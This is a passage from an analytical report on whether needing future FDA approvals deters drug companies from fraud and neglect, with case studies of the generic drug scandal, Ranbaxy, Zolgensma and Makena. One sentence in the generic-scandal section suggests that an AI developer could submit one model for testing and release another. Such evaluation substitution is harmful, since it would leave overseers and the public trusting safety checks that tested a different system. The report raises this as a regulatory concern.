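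Investors can apply similar pressure if they know what the FDA thinks of a drug, but often they have not known. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that FDA staff studied companies' announcements to investors about rejection letters in 2015 and found that 85% did not mention the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters. Publication matters most to small companies, because many depend on a single product. A commentator quoted by PharmaVoice warned that a critical letter could lead investors to withdraw and the company's value to plummet.

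Publishing the FDA's rejection letters gives a small company a reason to care about the agency's opinion even if it will never submit another drug. But the letters describe only the problems that reviewers noticed. Publication may therefore make a company more tempted to hide a bad trial result, because investors will be able to read the rejection if an honest application fails.

### Faster review for other reasons

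If good standing brings faster reviews, it is worth less when companies can get fast reviews in other ways. In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aims to cut a review to one or two months. The agency said the vouchers would go to companies that served national priorities, which came to include making medicines in the United States and lowering their prices. The first nine, awarded in October 2025, included one for making the anaesthetic ketamine domestically. In November, obesity drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers as the two companies agreed with the White House to cut prices.

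For the invented company, cutting a ten-month review to two months would be worth about $167 million on one drug, more than twice the estimated benefit of having six more past submissions. A company that can gain so much from a price agreement or a new American factory needs a good reputation with reviewers less. The vouchers could instead strengthen the future-approval incentive if the FDA refused them to companies with a record of misconduct, because those companies would lose the chance of a much faster review as well as their good standing.

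## Falsified data in drug applications: generic makers, Ranbaxy and Zolgensma

The FDA's policy of freezing applications from companies that submit false data grew out of a scandal among American generic drug makers in the late 1980s. Later cases involved Ranbaxy, an Indian generic maker whose American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013 to lying to the FDA, and Novartis, whose subsidiary AveXis won approval for the gene therapy Zolgensma in 2019 with an application that contained manipulated animal data. All of these companies needed repeated approvals from the agency, but that did not prevent the offences. The effect on their later applications differed greatly.

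### The generic drug scandal

Since 1984, a company that wants to sell a copy of an existing drug has not had to repeat the clinical trials. It mainly has to show that it can make the drug reliably and that the copy is bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs it as it does the original. Approval therefore depends largely on a few small tests. The first copies to reach the market also tend to earn the most, so companies care a great deal about whose application the reviewers review first.

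By the late 1980s, some generic makers suspected that FDA reviewers were favouring their rivals. According to Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress, Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), the agency would not investigate their complaints without proof, so one company hired a private investigator. He searched his target's rubbish on collection nights and put it back before the collectors came. His findings exposed an FDA employee, and the inquiry that followed uncovered fraud at a number of companies. Mylan, which had hired the investigator, also sued two former FDA chemists and several competitors in June 1989 over the agency's handling of 23 drugs, as Pink Sheet's *Former Generic Industry Exec Who Went Undercover For DOJ No Longer Debarred* recounts.

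A House subcommittee led by John Dingell began its own investigation in July 1988. FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) reported that four agency employees had accepted illegal payments and eleven companies had falsified data. Charles Chang, a review chemist, had taken more than $78,000. Pink Sheet reported that he received a year of work release, a $10,000 fine and 1,000 hours of community service.

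Every company that paid FDA employees had also submitted fraudulent data, according to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991). The need for future approvals may even have encouraged the payments, because a company with many drugs to submit had good reason to want a friendly reviewer.

Some companies had one product tested and sold another, a practice called product substitution. Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch* describes how Vitarine reportedly put Dyazide, a brand-name blood pressure drug, into its own capsules and sent them to a laboratory for comparison with Dyazide, so the two were bound to match. Prosecutors charged Bolar Pharmaceutical with a similar switch. Volkswagen later deceived regulators by making its cars run more cleanly during tests. An AI developer could similarly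 submit one version of a model for testing and release another.

The deception continued after investigators arrived. When an FDA inspector asked Par Pharmaceutical for the sample it had used in its tests, a Par employee handed over one from current production. Dingell suspected that Par had tested the brand-name drug instead of its own. Prosecutors also accused a Bolar manager, Juan Rodriguez, of rewriting a research notebook before giving it to the FDA.

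By 1992, courts had convicted eight companies (Investor's Business Daily, 1992). Par and its subsidiary Quad paid only $400,400 in fines for the illegal payments (Pink Sheet, *Par/Quad Fined Over $400,000 for Illegal Gratuities Paid by Former Execs*). Bolar agreed to pay more than $10 million (Los Angeles Times, *Pharmaceutical Firm to Pay Huge Fines*, 1991). The FDA also moved to withdraw its approval of two Bolar drugs, including the company's copy of Dyazide.

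### Freezing a company's applications

In September 1991, the FDA published what it now calls the Application Integrity Policy. Under the policy, it stops scientific review of a company's pending applications until it has checked whether their data are reliable. It can also withdraw approvals that it granted based on fraudulent data.

FDA's 1998 staff instructions, *Application Integrity Policy*, explain when to invoke the policy. There should generally be a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about the data. Fraud, bribery and false statements count, and so do careless errors if they make the data unreliable. FDA does not need a criminal conviction or proof of intent. It can freeze review of one application, every application from a factory or everything the company submits. If the doubts concern only a single application, staff should normally deal with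 them in the ordinary review.

The agency froze applications in which it had not yet found anything wrong because, during the generic drug scandal, when it found fraud in one of a company's applications, it usually found more in others.

In 1991 one critic argued that this amounted to banning companies, which Congress had not authorised. The FDA replied that it was not punishing anyone and only wanted to avoid wasting its reviewers' time on invalid data. A threat to check data is more believable than a threat to punish, as Carpenter's model suggests, but it is also more limited, because the FDA has no reason to keep the company waiting once the data pass.

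The policy also lets staff continue reviewing a product during a freeze if it promises a major medical advance, is medically necessary or has only one supplier. A freeze is therefore less of a threat to a company with a breakthrough drug than to one with another copy of a common pill.

To end a freeze, a company has to hire an outside consultant to search for every wrongful act, share the findings with the FDA and remove the people involved from positions of authority. It must withdraw any questionable applications and carry out a plan to prevent further offences, which inspectors then verify. To replace fraudulent data, it has to submit a new application, and a senior executive must certify that the contents are true.

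The FDA does its own checks because outside audits can fail. According to a congressional memo quoted by Pink Sheet, four supposedly audited applications from the generic maker American Therapeutics still contained false reports about batch sizes.

The policy does little to encourage companies to confess. After the FDA published the proposed policy in December 1990, one comment pointed out that a company that discovered fraud had no incentive to come forward if it thought the FDA was unlikely to find it. The agency agreed that this was important but said the policy was the wrong place to address it. It also declined to make a general exception for companies that cooperated, although cooperation could help them prove that their other data were sound.

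The FDA has seldom used the policy. Its *Application Integrity Policy List* names eleven firms, five of which have gone out of business, including Superpharm, which was convicted in the generic scandal. The list's revision history records only five additions since 2003, the last in October 2011. Of those five firms, the quickest to get off the list took about 18 months and the slowest about ten years, while Ranbaxy is still on it.

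### Banning companies and individuals

The Generic Drug Enforcement Act of May 1992 gave the FDA the power to ban offenders, a penalty called debarment that usually follows a criminal conviction. If a company commits a federal felony connected with the development or approval of a generic drug, the FDA must bar it from submitting generic applications for one to ten years. A second such ban within ten years is permanent. For lesser crimes, the agency may impose a ban of up to five years.

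The law is harsher on individuals. Someone convicted of a federal felony connected with the approval of any drug is permanently barred from working in any capacity for a company with a drug application. That could deter even a research director who expects to leave before anyone discovers the fraud. But the FDA sometimes lifts bans on individuals. It had lifted five permanent ones by 2008, and it also ended the ban on a former executive of a generic drug maker who had worked undercover for the Justice Department.

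Companies have had much less to fear. *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), a report by the Republican staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, found that the FDA had debarred no companies in more than 15 years. It had debarred 71 people, almost half of them for their part in the generic drug scandal. Since 2000, it had taken more than three years on average after a conviction to begin debarment proceedings.

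The staff also pointed out a large gap in the law. If a generic company and a brand-name company were both convicted of falsifying data in their applications, the FDA could debar only the generic one. Companies that develop new drugs therefore cannot lose the right to apply under this law, though Carpenter and Ezell's argument is based on those companies' dependence on future approvals.

The FDA's public debarment list, which has entries up to February 2026, includes about 150 people and no companies. Chang and Rodriguez are both on it, more than 30 years after their bans began.

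### Ranbaxy

Dinesh Thakur, a former senior manager at Ranbaxy, reported the company to the FDA in 2005. In February 2006, inspectors visited its factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India. The events that followed are unusually well documented because Ranbaxy later sued the agency, and Judge Beryl Howell reviewed the record in *Ranbaxy Laboratories, Ltd et al v. Burwell et al* (2015).

In June 2006 the FDA sent Ranbaxy a warning letter. FDA tests had found that some drugs from the factory lost strength within three to six months of release, well before they expired. The letter said that until Ranbaxy corrected the problems, officials would recommend withholding approval of any new application that named the factory.

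Ranbaxy now risked losing later approvals, which is the condition the future-approval incentive depends on. But the company resisted giving the FDA audits by its consultant, Parexel, claiming they were privileged. By the end of 2007 a criminal investigation was under way, and Ranbaxy had lost its application for the antibiotic clarithromycin because of the dispute. It could otherwise have sold the drug from the start of 2008. Ranbaxy presumably accepted this loss because it feared that the audits would do it more harm in the criminal case.

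The FDA also failed to enforce its own hold. The first company to challenge a brand-name drug's patents with a generic application can win 180 days as the only generic competitor, which can be worth several hundred million dollars. For applications under the current rules, the company usually forfeits this right unless it gets tentative approval within 30 months. Tentative approval means the application meets the FDA's requirements, but a patent or another company's exclusive rights still prevent the sale.

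In June 2007, two days before that deadline for its copy of the prostate drug tamsulosin, Ranbaxy's lawyers threatened to sue. The FDA's generic drug office granted tentative approval even though the hold was still in place, and did the same for four more Ranbaxy drugs over the following year. Howell compared the process to a game of telephone, because officials had begun copying the justification from earlier emails without asking whether it still applied.

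In March 2008 inspectors visited what Ranbaxy called a new plant and concluded that it was an extension of Paonta Sahib. One employee had signed off on work done in his absence. That September the agency blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs. It made an exception for capsules of the antiviral drug ganciclovir because nobody else supplied them.

The FDA invoked the Application Integrity Policy in February 2009, three years after the first inspection and more than three years after Thakur's report. In *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*, Karst (2009) called this step unusual. The agency had found a "pattern and practice" of untrue statements, but it froze only applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib (FDA, 2009). The U.S. Department of Justice later said in *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy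 Laboratories* that Ranbaxy had backdated tests and submitted results for samples that did not exist.

The company could still win approvals for drugs made at plants outside the freeze. In November 2011 the FDA approved its generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that had been the best-selling medicine in the world, which Ranbaxy was to make in New Jersey. Less than three months after the launch, the Justice Department filed a settlement with the company in court, as Rediff's *Major blow to Ranbaxy's American dream* (2012) reported. The settlement did not affect the approval of the generic Lipitor, according to Drug Topics' *Ranbaxy accepts consent decree, permanent injunction*.

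The FDA may have had little choice but to let Ranbaxy sell generic Lipitor. Ranbaxy held the exclusive right to sell the first generic, and other generic makers usually have to wait for the company that holds that right. Blocking Ranbaxy could have kept every generic version off the market.

The patent on Diovan, a blood pressure drug, expired in September 2012, but the FDA had still not approved Ranbaxy's copy (FDA Law Blog, *FDA and Ranbaxy Prevail in Dispute Over Generic DIOVAN 180-Day Exclusivity*). The agency nevertheless let Ranbaxy keep its exclusivity, which blocked Mylan from selling a rival version (Bates, 2012, *Mylan Laboratories Limited et al v. Food and Drug Administration et al*). Ranbaxy's copy did not win approval until June 2014. The delay harmed patients and Mylan, which had no part in it, while Ranbaxy lost time but kept its exclusivity.

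Other parts of the 2012 settlement cost the company more. Ranbaxy gave up any exclusivity on three pending drugs and risked losing it on several others, according to Fierce Pharma's *Department of Justice files consent decree of permanent injunction against Ranbaxy*. It also withdrew 27 generic applications (Gaffney, 2012, *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*). An analyst quoted by Business Standard guessed that the three exclusive rights were for copies of Provigil, Diovan and Valcyte and would have brought in $186 million in sales. He was wrong about at least Diovan and Valcyte, since Ranbaxy still had claims on both after the settlement.

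In May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Four of them were for knowingly making false statements to the FDA, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) reports that the company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur was entitled to $48.6 million of the money, according to Down To Earth's *Ranbaxy to pay $500 million to settle cases in US*.

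The plea does not seem to have led to debarment. Howell's account of the company's punishments does not mention debarment, and the FDA was still considering Ranbaxy's applications in late 2014. According to the House staff, the agency used debarment only for offences connected with product applications, not for crimes committed after approval. This practice may have spared Ranbaxy if its false statements concerned drugs already on sale.

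Ranbaxy's largest losses may have come later. In November 2014 the FDA revoked two of the tentative approvals it had granted during the hold, for copies of Valcyte and the heartburn drug Nexium. Ranbaxy lost its exclusivity on Valcyte that day and on Nexium in January 2015. Some expected generic Nexium to be one of the most lucrative generic launches in years, according to FDA Law Blog's *Whoomp! There It Is! The Other Shoe Hits the Floor* (2015). If exclusivity was worth $250 million for each drug, losing both would have cost Ranbaxy as much as the 2013 settlement.

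Ranbaxy lost these rights because the factory had been out of compliance when the FDA granted the tentative approvals, not because the two applications contained false data. An audit had found no untrue statements in either. The FDA noticed the compliance problem only in 2014, when competitors were ready to sell their own copies, and it revoked the approvals. Howell upheld the revocation, although she wrote that the agency's practices raised "grave concerns".

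The FDA carried out its threat, but slowly and mostly against particular factories. It repeatedly made exceptions to its hold when the company threatened to sue, and it let in a drug that patients could not get elsewhere. Companies watching the case would have learned that lying to the FDA could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but also that a company under investigation could still launch one of the most valuable generics ever sold.

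The penalties did not quickly change Ranbaxy either. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* shows that the agency stopped two more of Ranbaxy's Indian factories from supplying the United States, in September 2013 and January 2014. By then the company had new owners. The family that controlled it had agreed to sell its stake to the Japanese drug maker Daiichi Sankyo in June 2008, three months before the first import ban. An arbitration tribunal later found that the sellers had concealed the investigation and ordered them to pay damages. The prospect of later approvals was a weak incentive for people who were about to sell the company.

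### Zolgensma

Zolgensma is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles and, in its most severe form, kills most untreated children before age two. AveXis developed it, and Novartis bought AveXis in 2018. The FDA approved the treatment on 24 May 2019, and Novartis priced a single dose at $2.1 million.

On 28 June, AveXis told the FDA that someone had manipulated data in the application. The data came from mouse tests that the company used to compare the strength of different versions of the product. In August the agency announced that AveXis had known about the problem before the approval. Inspectors found that it had known since 14 March, ten weeks before the approval and 15 weeks before it told the agency. Novartis said it had wanted to complete its own investigation first.

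The FDA said the manipulated data were a small part of the application, the results in children were unaffected and the drug should stay on sale. It also said it might seek civil or criminal penalties, but none followed. In 2020 Novartis said the agency had closed its inspection with a classification that left any corrections to the company.

AveXis had a lot to gain from waiting to report the allegation. Reporting it in March could have delayed the approval, because the FDA would have had to find out which data it could trust before making its decision. For the hypothetical company described earlier, a three-month delay would have cost more than $60 million. Families of children with the disease would also have had to wait, which gave AveXis an argument for silence unrelated to profit.

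Neither of the rules that followed the generic scandal affected Novartis. The debarment law did not apply, since there was no conviction and the drug was not a generic. The company is also not on the FDA's list of frozen applicants. The decision not to freeze its applications was consistent with the policy, under which staff are supposed to handle doubts about a single application in the ordinary review and may make exceptions for important treatments.

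The episode does not seem to have affected Novartis's other drugs. The FDA approved two new ones, one for an eye disease and one for sickle cell disease, within four months of its August announcement. In October 2019 it halted part of a trial of a version of Zolgensma injected into the spine, but it did so because of inflammation seen in animals. It approved that version in November 2025. Nothing public shows whether reviewers examined the company's later data more closely.

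The company still acted as though its standing with the agency mattered. It removed the scientists it held responsible, one of whom denied wrongdoing, and promised to tell the FDA about any credible allegation of this kind within five business days. It made that promise after the affair became public and senators demanded an explanation, so fear of slower reviews was not the only possible motive.

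### Who discovered the frauds

A rival's investigator exposed the generic makers, a former manager, Thakur, reported Ranbaxy, and AveXis eventually reported itself. FDA inspectors collected much of the evidence against Ranbaxy, but they went to Paonta Sahib after Thakur had told the agency what was wrong.

Inspections are also inconsistent. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, analysed more than 14,000 FDA inspections of about 3,700 drug factories over 14 years. Some inspectors were 30% more likely than the median inspector to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely, even after adjusting for differences between factories. Training and experience explained part of the variation. A company's chance of detection, one of the terms in the compliance inequality, therefore depends partly on which inspector arrives. The study covered manufacturing violations,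 so it cannot show how often inspectors miss falsified data.

When inspectors find serious problems, their superiors may choose not to act. At a Mylan factory, inspectors discovered bins of shredded documents, including quality-control records, in areas where the company was supposed to keep every piece of paper. FDA staff drafted a warning letter, but the agency never sent it, according to Financial Advisor's *America's Love Affair with Cheap Drugs Has a Hidden Cost*. In July 2017, when Mylan was the second-largest generic maker, senior officials apparently decided on a milder response.

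The FDA was also slow to act against drugs approved based on suspect tests by Cetero Research, a contract laboratory. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reported that the agency had finished reviewing only 21 of 53 new submissions and would not name the drugs involved. Officials said they had found no differences between the generics and the originals and no sign of harm to patients. That is a reasonable defence of leaving the drugs on sale, but withholding their names also protected the companies' reputations.

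### Comparing the cases

| | Generic makers | Ranbaxy | AveXis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the offence | Approval without a genuine test, or a quicker review | Approvals and continued sales of many drugs | No delay to a $2.1 million treatment |
| Who revealed it | A competitor | A former manager | The company itself |
| Time taken | Varied between companies | More than three years from report to freeze, almost eight to guilty plea | 15 weeks from the company's knowledge to its report |
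| Effect on later approvals | Frozen reviews for some companies | A freeze on one factory's data, 27 applications withdrawn and at least five exclusive rights lost | None made public |

Ranbaxy lost the most. Its offences were widespread, and other companies could mostly replace its drugs. AveXis had a treatment that few other products could match, and the damage to its application was limited, so the FDA had less reason and less freedom to act against it. The cases differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered more, but they suggest that a company's later approvals are safest when it makes something patients cannot get elsewhere.

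In all three cases, companies that needed future approvals still deceived their regulator. We can't tell from these cases how many other companies considered falsifying data and decided against it. Suppose 100 companies have an opportunity to cheat. If the fear of losing later approvals deters 90 of them and the FDA catches the other ten, the public learns of ten frauds. The public would also learn of ten if the fear deterred nobody and the FDA caught one company in ten. Checking a random sample of applications for false data would help distinguish these situations, but the investigations of the generic makers, Ranbaxy and AveXis all began with a specific accusation.

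## Studies that drug firms promise to finish after approval

The FDA often approves a drug while some questions about it are still open, and the company promises to answer them in later studies. Since the company can already sell the drug, its reasons to finish those studies must come from needing approval for future drugs or from the threat of a penalty.

The FDA distinguishes requirements from commitments. A requirement is a study that a company must do by law, such as a trial to investigate a suspected side effect or a study of an adult drug in children. A commitment is a study that the law does not require but the company agrees in writing to do.

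Some of the most important requirements follow accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992 for serious diseases that lack good treatments. The agency approves the drug on early or indirect evidence, such as tumour shrinkage, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The trials behind these approvals often have few patients and no control group, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the drug helps. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, counted 344 accelerated approvals between June 1992 and December 2024.

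### How many studies companies finish

*Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) tracked the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. By 2013, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 study commitments, or 31%.

The newest official figures, in the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* (April 2026), show the status of these studies in September 2024. Of the 316 studies that the FDA had required in fiscal year 2018, companies had fulfilled 112, or 35%, and were late with 75. The FDA had released them from another 64, usually because a study was no longer feasible or useful or the drug was no longer on sale. The rest were on schedule or awaiting the agency's decision.

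Companies did better with voluntary commitments and fulfilled 69 of the 100 they made that year. They had fulfilled 44% of requirements and commitments combined after six or seven years, which is higher than Moore and Furberg's 31%, but these companies also had at least a year longer.

Companies keep voluntary promises more often than legal obligations, partly because the promises often involve less work. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, a study of drugs approved from 2009 to 2012, found that only 33 of 331 commitments called for a new clinical trial.

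*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, July 2026) reports a more favourable figure. Maximilian Siebert and colleagues studied drugs approved between 2016 and 2023 and found that companies had completed 76 of 88 trials, or 86%, by the end of 2023. But the FDA sets about 300 requirements a year, so 88 trials over eight years is a small part of what it asks for. The two results are compatible if companies usually finish the trials that Siebert's team could identify and are slower with everything else.

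Companies also neglect duties that cost them almost nothing. They owed the FDA 750 annual progress reports in fiscal year 2024, but sent 66 late and did not send 101 at all. A company that wanted to impress the agency before its next application would presumably submit these reports on time.

### Carpenter's explanation from 2006

Carpenter argued in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* (2006) that the FDA loses most of its power over a company once it approves the drug. Before approval, a company responds quickly and completely if the agency wants a change to a trial. If a company ignored its commitments after approval, the FDA could not fine it or restrict its advertising. It could only suspend the approval, which would also punish patients and their doctors. Companies knew that the agency would rarely do this, so their promises were "essentially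 unenforceable".

Carpenter also doubted that the FDA was keen to discover its own mistakes. The office that approved new drugs kept legal authority over them afterwards, while the agency's drug safety specialists could only advise that office. David Graham, one of those specialists, told a Senate committee in 2004 that the division approving a drug "regards it as its own child".

Carpenter's main evidence was that companies had not started 68% of the 1,191 studies they had promised by September 2004. The figure was 71% three years later, according to MM+M (2008). These numbers probably made companies look worse than they were. The FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* describes how consultants checked the agency's backlog of studies from September 2007. The agency's records listed 63% as pending, meaning not yet started, but the consultants found that only 14% were pending and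 that companies had already submitted or fulfilled half of the studies. Some of the pending studies were also not yet due.

The correction helps the companies' reputation but raises a different problem for the idea that they comply to protect their future approvals. For years the FDA could not tell from its own records which companies had finished their studies on time, so it could hardly have held a late study against a company's next drug.

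Carpenter's 2006 account is also hard to reconcile with the argument he later made with Ezell. In 2006 he wrote that a company loses its incentive to conform strictly to the FDA's wishes once a drug is approved. Yet most of the large companies he had in mind still needed approval for other drugs, and the later argument relies on that need as the incentive to comply. The two claims are consistent only if the FDA treats each drug largely on its own, so that being late with one study does little harm to the company's next application.

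### Fines since 2007

Congress responded in 2007 with a law that let the FDA order safety studies after approval and fine companies that failed to carry them out. A company breaks this law if it misses the original schedule without good cause. The law set the basic fine at up to $250,000 per violation. If the violation continued after a written notice, the fine could grow each month, up to $10 million in a single proceeding.

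The maximum fine of $10 million is about two weeks' profit for the invented company from earlier, whose drug earns $250 million a year. Suppose a safety study would reveal a side effect that cuts sales by a tenth. Delaying the result would gain the company $25 million a year, which would more than cover the maximum fine within five months.

Companies have good reason to expect bad news from these studies. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that the FDA demanded a label change or some other safety measure after about half of the study requirements that companies fulfilled in 2014. Yet it also found that companies completed most required studies on schedule between 2008 and 2014, which such small fines do not easily explain.

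The FDA's figures for September 2024 allow a rough comparison between duties with different penalties.

| Type of study | Still open | Behind schedule | Share behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trials after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Safety studies under the 2007 law | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Studies in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Voluntary commitments | 386 | 79 | 20% |

A company that neglects a confirmatory trial can lose its drug's approval, and one that neglects a safety study can be fined. At the time of these figures, the law allowed neither penalty for a late study in children. Companies were therefore behind schedule most often on the required studies that carried the least risk of punishment, as Carpenter's explanation would predict. But this pattern is suggestive at best, because trials in children are also hard to recruit for, and voluntary commitments, which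 carry no legal penalty, were behind schedule less often than safety studies.

### Late confirmatory trials

The 17% figure for confirmatory trials understates how often they have run late, because it covers only trials that were still open. Many of those were for recent approvals with deadlines years away, and trials that had already finished late are left out. *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports research by Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues, who checked trials against their agreed due dates. For drugs approved from January 2012 to July 2021, companies missed the due date for more than half of the trials and faced few consequences.

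Most accelerated approvals for cancer drugs are eventually either converted to full approval or withdrawn. According to *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, the FDA granted accelerated approval for 167 uses of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, it had converted 102 of these to full approval, 31 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still pending. The median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

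*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that had won full approval. Those with little apparent benefit or with safety concerns at the start took longer to win it, and those with a large benefit in the confirmatory trial won it sooner. We would expect this pattern if companies moved faster when they expected good results, but also if every company tried equally hard, because a large benefit shows up in a trial sooner than a small one.

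A failed trial doesn't end sales immediately either. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study of four cancer drug uses whose accelerated approvals were later withdrawn. The first bad results became public 12 to 113 months after approval, and the withdrawals followed one to 47 months after that.

### Makena, 2011 to 2023

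Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. In the 463-woman trial behind its approval, 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The FDA treated a later birth as a sign that the baby would probably be healthier, and granted accelerated approval in February 2011.

The confirmatory trial had begun in 2009, but it took almost a decade to produce results. American doctors were already prescribing the treatment and few pregnant women in the United States wanted to risk getting a placebo, so researchers found most of the 1,708 participants abroad, mainly in Russia and Ukraine. In March 2019 AMAG Pharmaceuticals, which then owned Makena, announced that the trial had failed. About 11% of women gave birth before 35 weeks whether they received the drug or a placebo, and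 the babies of those who received the drug were no healthier.

That October, the FDA's outside advisers voted nine to seven in favour of withdrawing Makena. The agency's drug centre proposed the withdrawal a year later. The company asked for a hearing, which the FDA held in October 2022, and this time the advisers voted 14 to one for withdrawal. In March 2023 Covis, which had bought AMAG, offered to wind down sales. The FDA rejected the plan and withdrew its approval on 6 April 2023, 49 months after AMAG announced the failure and more than 12 years after the drug went on sale.

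The company could argue that Makena might still help American women at higher risk, because women in the second trial were much less likely to give birth early than those in the first, even on the placebo. It also broke no rule by asking for a hearing. But AMAG's sales of Makena had exceeded $300 million in 2018, and any owner would have been reluctant to give up even a fraction of that while the procedure allowed sales to continue.

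Makena's owners also had few drugs in development to protect. Makena passed from one company to another several times, and AMAG had only a few products. A large drug maker might have given in sooner to stay on good terms with the agency. However, the makers of the four cancer treatments in Healio's report sold those same drugs for other diseases, and at least one withdrawal still took almost four years.

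### The 2022 law and its results so far

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. According to HCPLive, the law also made companies report their progress every six months and clarified the procedure for withdrawing approval. A company that objects to a withdrawal can no longer demand the kind of hearing Covis got, but it can still appeal in writing and meet the commissioner.

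The rule about starting early would have made no difference to Makena, whose trial had begun before the approval, but the new procedure might have. The FDA first used it against Pepaxto, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, and withdrew the approval in February 2024, as RAPS reported. The agency took less than eight months from its formal proposal to its decision, compared with 30 months for Makena. But Pepaxto was an easier case because its maker had already stopped selling it in the United States.

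Companies seem to be starting their trials earlier. The FDA gave accelerated approval to 11 novel drugs in 2023, and Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that only one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had no confirmatory study under way or completed at the time. Pink Sheet attributed this to the new law.

It is harder to say whether companies are finishing sooner. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* covered the decade to 2023. The time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, but the time to full approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. The study's 2023 cutoff may explain part of the fall, because a drug approved in 2019 could not have spent 9.9 years on the market by then. Most of these approvals also came before the law. The median cancer drug takes about three years to win full approval, so the first large group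 of trials under the new rules should only now be producing results.

The FDA warns against comparing the share of late studies from one year to the next, because the set of studies changes as old ones are removed and new ones are added. A fair test would track the studies promised for all drugs approved in 2023 until the studies are due, and compare them with those for drugs approved in, say, 2018.

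Companies might also avoid the new rules altogether. A study of 385 cancer drug approvals between 2006 and 2025, reported by RAPS, raised concern that the FDA was underusing accelerated approval. Approvals based on trials without a comparison group, or on how many tumours responded, had become more common. If the FDA grants full approval on such evidence, the company has no legal duty to run a confirmatory trial.

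### Slow recruitment and other innocent delays

Some studies are late through no fault of the company. The USC Schaeffer Center (2025) considers recruitment one of the biggest difficulties. Before approval, a patient may have to join a trial to get a new drug. After approval, a doctor can prescribe it, so the patient has little reason to join a trial and risk being given something else. Many trials also last for years, and participants drop out.

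The FDA counts a study as delayed if it has fallen behind its original schedule, even when the agency has accepted that the company needs more time. Some of the 489 required studies that were behind schedule in September 2024 therefore belonged to companies that were doing all they could.

But slow recruitment is also convenient for a company that would rather not know the study's result. The company can open too few trial sites, offer patients an unattractive comparison treatment, or start looking for participants only once the drug is on sale. An official reading a progress report would struggle to tell this from bad luck, and an inspector would have no false document to find, so deliberate delay is much safer for a company than inventing patients before approval.

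The 2022 law helps with both kinds of delay. A company that has enrolled many of its patients before approval has fewer left to find afterwards and fewer opportunities to stall.

### Illegal marketing and kickbacks

Companies with full pipelines have often broken other laws after approval. Denis Arnold and two co-authors examined 26 large drug companies from 2003 to 2016. Authorities imposed more than $33 billion in penalties on 22 of them (85%), according to UNC Charlotte's *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices*. Most of the companies were involved in illegal activity for four years or more. The most common offences were overcharging, paying kickbacks and marketing drugs for uses the FDA had not approved (off-label marketing).

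The need for future approvals should have given these companies a strong incentive to comply, and particularly not to market drugs off-label, since that bypasses FDA approval. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other diseases, so a company that promotes those uses can win new customers without running the trials the FDA would demand.

The financial penalties were small by industry standards. Spread evenly, $33 billion is about $107 million a year for each penalized company, less than the hypothetical company would lose from a six-month delay to one drug.

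Kickbacks, usually payments to doctors to prescribe a drug, paid especially well. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturer Kickback Resolutions and Associated Financial Penalties, 2000-2025*, Liu, Ross and colleagues (2026) identified 64 cases that drug makers had settled with the US government. The penalties equalled 2.2% of the drugs' US revenue during the years of the alleged violations. STAT News (2026) put the penalties at nearly $10.25 billion for the 46 cases with complete data, which implies sales of more than $460 billion. If kickbacks produced even a twentieth of those sales, they brought in more than twice the penalties in revenue. The companies still had to pay for the kickbacks and make the drugs, but they could also hope to avoid being caught.

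In 30 of the 64 cases, the company also signed a corporate integrity agreement, accepting closer supervision for several years. This supervision resembles the treatment of the strict group in Harrington's model, but it did not always work. Eleven companies settled more than once, and Novartis settled four times.

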